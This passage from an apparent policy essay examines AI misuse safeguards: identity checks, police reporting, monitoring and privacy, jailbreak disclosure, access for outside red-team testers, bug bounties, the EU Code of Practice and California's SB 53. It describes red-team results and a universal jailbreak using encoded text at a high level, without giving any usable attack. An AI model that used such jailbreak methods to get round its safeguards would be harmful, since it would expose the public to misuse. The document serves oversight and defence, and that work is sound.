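Besides making bans last longer and deterring some attackers, identity data lets a developer link accounts that share a verified owner.

Identity checks attach names to logs of questions that would otherwise be anonymous. They exclude people who have no accepted documents and deter some who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from an abusive partner. A well-funded attacker can buy or borrow an identity, so the checks may stop more of these legitimate users than serious criminals.

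Developers can limit the damage to privacy by asking for identity only where it adds the most protection, as trusted access schemes do for dangerous capabilities. They could also have an outside firm check identity documents and pass on only a code that stays the same for each person. The developer could then enforce a ban without learning anyone's name, although the firm would hold a list of identities that thieves would want. Estimating a user's age from their behaviour, which OpenAI lists among its uses of data in Europe, requires no document but does not stop a banned adult from coming back.

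### Reports to the police

A ban removes a dangerous person from one service, but they can move to another or download an open-weight model. Stopping them outside the service requires a report to the authorities.

American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known illegal material, which rarely flags an innocent person and requires no judgement about what a user meant.

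Developers have to judge when threats of violence warrant telling the police, and a Canadian case made this a public argument in 2026. OpenAI had banned an account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police, but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then made its criteria more flexible, because a user can be dangerous without telling a chatbot the target, means and timing of an attack.

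The argument for a lower threshold is that staff had already noticed the account, so reporting it would have taken little effort and might have saved lives. But developers see an enormous number of alarming messages from novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. If a developer forwarded all 285 flags in the example, 70% of its reports would concern innocent people. Some would get a visit from armed officers, and others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts that they could have been talked out of.

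OpenAI seems right to have lowered its threshold for contacting the police, since few people planning an attack will describe the whole plan. But a lower threshold is acceptable only if a trained person reads the conversation before anyone calls the police, and this review conflicts with arrangements that prevent developers' staff from reading any conversations. A developer that receives only a conversation's category and severity would have little to report unless the customer chose to share more.

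### The civil-liberties case and the security case

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties group, accepted in its comments on NIST's second draft that monitoring for misuse matters. But it argued that this doesn't justify methods that require developers to "indiscriminately access user interactions", especially as people may enter highly sensitive information. It said developers don't need such methods, and pointed to techniques like Clio that show them only anonymised, grouped data. The draft already told developers to maintain users' privacy while monitoring, and recommended tiered detection partly for that reason. The Center wanted NIST to go further and encourage all developers to adopt robust privacy-preserving techniques.

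The security reply is that a developer can use anonymous summaries to find a problem but not to identify whom to ban. Anthropic adds that a developer can't reliably spot misuse spread over sessions and accounts if it discards each interaction immediately. It also reports that attackers have stolen business customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour.

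This is a good argument for storing data somewhere, but it doesn't show that the developer must hold the data or that its staff must read it. Anthropic's move to customer-held storage, less than three months after it imposed the 30-day rule, supports the Center on that point. Even if nobody at the developer looks at stored conversations, hackers can steal them and governments can demand them. Anthropic handles law enforcement requests for the content of conversations as well as for other records.

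The Center's position is weaker for rare, catastrophic misuse. Finding five dangerous requests among 10 million requires searching all of them, which is indiscriminate in the ordinary sense. A developer can limit how much of the searching people do, how long it keeps the data, and the consequences for users who are wrongly flagged.

So far, businesses get the strongest limits on what developers can see. A bank can hold its own records and encryption keys and have its own staff check the flags. Someone who asks a consumer chatbot about an illness or a crime has none of these options, even though the Center had most reason to worry about people like them.

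## Transparency and outside checking

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own safeguards, and they have an interest in making that evidence look good. An outsider who can't check a claim like "extremely difficult to jailbreak" has little reason to rely on it. But the details that would let an outsider check the claim might also help an attacker.

NIST recommends that developers publish regular reports that describe their safeguards with as much detail "as can be shared without rendering the safeguards ineffective". Some details may be so sensitive that a developer shares them only with national security authorities. This standard lets developers withhold more about some kinds of information than others.

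### The list of safeguards, the error rates and the jailbreak

A developer can usually publish the list of its safeguards, since attackers can work out much of it by using the product. For example, a refusal in the model's own words looks different from an answer that a classifier cuts off halfway. Anthropic's paper on two-stage classifiers goes further than a list, giving the design and even the weights used to combine the two scores. These details probably help attackers little, because they can't see either score.

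NIST also asks developers to explain how safeguards differ between distribution channels, a riskier disclosure. If a developer reveals that its business product lacks one of the chatbot's classifiers, attackers learn which product is less protected. But customers also learn that they need to add their own classifier, and the developer has a reason to close the gap before publishing.

A developer shouldn't rely heavily on a safeguard that stops working once people know about it, because former employees can reveal it and users can discover it by comparing their results. There is still a case for keeping some safeguards secret. Anthropic argued that it could target Fable 5's hidden safeguards more narrowly because users couldn't probe them.

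Overall error rates are also safe to publish. A miss rate of 5% doesn't reveal which 5% of harmful requests get through. The false-refusal rate is even less useful to an attacker, so a developer has no good safety reason to withhold it. There is also no good safety reason to withhold the sample size, the grading method or the hours the red team worked, and the rates mean little without them.

Error rates for each subject are more sensitive, because they show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. But a developer that publishes only its best result misleads readers. It could instead publish its worst result without naming the subject until it has fixed the problem. Attackers would soon find the subject if there were only five to try, but readers would still know how bad the worst case was.

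A working jailbreak clearly fails NIST's test. In the earlier example, copying a jailbreak from a forum cut the time needed for 50 answers from about 48 hours to eight. The developer and the testers who check the repair still need the full jailbreak. Other companies may need it too if it works on their models.

Keeping the jailbreak secret has a cost, because someone else may find it. Suppose other people would independently discover it at an average rate of once every 100 days. The chance that at least one of them does so during a 30-day silence is:

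> 1 − e^(−30/100) ≈ 26%

A delay in disclosing a weakness may be acceptable if the developer of a hosted model repairs it in the first week. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies people have already downloaded, so a delay mainly gives others time to prepare.

### Who sees what

Applied to four audiences, NIST's standard might lead to the following arrangement.

| Information | Public | Customers building on the model | Independent testers | Governments |
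|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of safeguards | Outline | Which ones cover their product and which they must add | Full design | Full design |
| Error rates | Overall rates and how the developer measured them | Rates for their product | Result for every test request | Results by subject |
| Working jailbreak | General description after the repair | A warning if they need to act | Full text, to test the repair | Full text if it could cause serious harm |

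Developers and testers already limit what they tell the public in several ways. One is to publish a redacted report. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report, for example, gives the time an expert needed to jailbreak two leading systems but doesn't name them. Readers can see that safeguards have improved, but customers can't use the result to choose a product. The names alone wouldn't have explained how to break either system, so the institute may have withheld them more because it needs companies' cooperation than to protect the public.

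In a confidential review, an outsider sees the sensitive material but the public gets only a conclusion. CAISI reviewed Fable 5's safeguards this way, and readers know its favourable conclusion only from Anthropic. They can't tell from it which attacks CAISI's researchers tried or for how long. The conclusion would be more credible if CAISI published it directly, with a short account of the work.

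Delaying disclosure gives the developer time to fix the problem first. In September 2025, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that government testers had found and the changes it made in response. Anthropic disclosed that the attack used encoded text and that its own tests had missed it. This is probably the best of the three examples for an outside reader, because the company admitted a specific failure and said what it did about it.

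### What outside testers need

The EU's code of practice includes unusually detailed terms for outside testers. Under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), evaluators should get:

- adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activity
- relevant information, such as the instructions the developer gives the model and past test results
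- enough time, with at least 20 business days as the suggested period for most evaluations
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support

For tests of safeguards, evaluators also need the grey-box access described earlier.

Testers in recent exercises had very different levels of access.

| Test | What the testers had | What readers learned |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, GPT-5.5 | An earlier version of the safeguards, but no chance to verify the final one | The testers broke the earlier version |
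| UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Extensive inside information over several rounds | The testers found jailbreaks in every round |
| CAISI, Fable 5 | The old and new safeguards | A favourable conclusion, as Anthropic reported it |
| FAR.AI, models from four companies | The public interface | The method, the names of the models and the estimated cost of breaking them |
| GAO, four chatbots | Covert use, without special treatment | The testers got viable attack plans in under 12 hours |

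The testers of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had privileged access, and the company that made each model reported the result. FAR.AI and GAO needed no such access and published their own findings. Five tests are too few to establish a general rule, but a tester that depends on a company for access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download a copy and test it without asking permission.

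Confidentiality terms can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders test 20 models and find serious weaknesses in ten. If the developers block eight of the ten unfavourable reports and none of the favourable ones, the public sees 12 reports, ten of which (83%) are favourable. A reader would conclude that serious weaknesses are much rarer than they are.

Developers and testers could prevent selective publication by announcing each test before anyone knows the result. Their contract could let the developer remove details that would help an attacker, but not the tester's conclusion, and require the tester to say what kind of material was removed. Readers should also know who paid the tester and who had the final say on publication.

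The Code partly addresses this. After releasing a model, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory normally can't block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. The Code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

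However, the access requirement doesn't apply if the model is considered at least as safe as an earlier one that met the Code's criteria. A company can also carry out the pre-release evaluations without outside evaluators if it searches early and fails to find qualified ones, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. When it does use outside evaluators, the company chooses them but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office.

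### Bounties and protection for researchers

A researcher who finds a jailbreak without being asked to look for one needs to know where to send it, when they may publish it, and whether the company will sue them or close their account. NIST recommends that developers answer these questions in a published disclosure policy. It also recommends paying bounties to people who report flaws under that policy and giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards.

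The terms of a bug bounty affect both what people look for and what the public learns. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks about biological weapons, someone who finds a serious cyber jailbreak gets nothing for reporting it. A company that pays only people who agree never to discuss their findings may fix a weakness without the public learning that it existed.

Anthropic's paper on its classifier bounty is a good example of what a company can publish. It gives the number of reports, the best results and the scoring rules, but no usable jailbreak.

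The Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against the independent evaluators it covers, as long as they follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. A company's promise not to retaliate can't stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action against an evaluator.

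Safeguards can also unintentionally hinder safety research. Automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher who tries 300 jailbreaks from a criminal who does the same. Some of the chatbots' safeguards suspended accounts in response to GAO's covert test. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Fable 5 in their study of rebuilt biological tools, the model refused, so the study has no result for it.

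Developers could give vetted researchers accounts on which the system records bans but doesn't enforce them. They can't offer these accounts to everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would make the same claim. Covert tests are also worth protecting, because the developer can't prepare for them. A quick appeal to restore a banned researcher's account would help, though the interruption might still spoil the test.

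Under the Code, companies should not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs during model evaluations unless the evaluators agree, but misuse monitoring often works by doing this. Evaluators who want to test such monitoring will have to give permission, preferably on the condition that the company does not train its safeguards on their attacks until the test ends.

### What the EU Code requires

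The Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A company that signs it must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company provides an interim report.

Samwald and colleagues require this report to describe every safety measure, how well it withstands attacks, and its limitations. The company must compare the risk with and without safeguards, provide all relevant test results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. These requirements would give the AI Office much of the information needed to dispute a safety case.

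The public gets much less. Companies publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so a company could comply without publishing any error rates.

Companies must also report serious incidents in which their model was involved. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

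| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report doesn't have to explain which safeguards failed. The company can include that analysis in a later update, and must submit it within 60 days of resolving the incident. The delay is reasonable for a complicated investigation, but other developers with the same weakness might have to wait months for a warning.

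According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or access to models. Until then, the AI Office had less power to check what companies told it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the main requirements are that companies publish a framework for managing risk, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must also publish transparency reports, and a state emergency office receives incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

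As enacted, the law allows companies to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Requiring a description is useful because readers can at least see that something is missing.

The law sets no minimum standard for safeguards, but a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards would be much harder to fine than one that promises to keep jailbreak success below 1%, so the penalty gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

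The law's coverage of incidents is also narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in New York and Illinois as well as California. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California has also adopted what the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits. Audits could address SB 53's main weakness if auditors test the safeguards, but not if they only check that a company followed its own procedures.

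### SaferAI's scores for company frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

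The results for misuse safeguards were particularly weak:

- No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.
- No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards were good enough to meet its own thresholds.
- Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described a process for outsiders to verify safeguards, and both left its use to their own discretion.
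- All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not how well their safeguards work. A company with good safeguards but a short framework would score badly, and one that ignored its detailed promises could score well. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI assessed Anthropic before the company adopted its February 2026 policy.

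Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU Code, which limits how long they can delay publication by the evaluators it covers. SaferAI did not count this commitment when it gave their frameworks zeros for non-interference. The zero is more worrying for companies that haven't signed.

Frameworks can also become weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally, but published its reasons at length. Outsiders can dispute those reasons, whereas a change is much harder to challenge when the company doesn't explain it.
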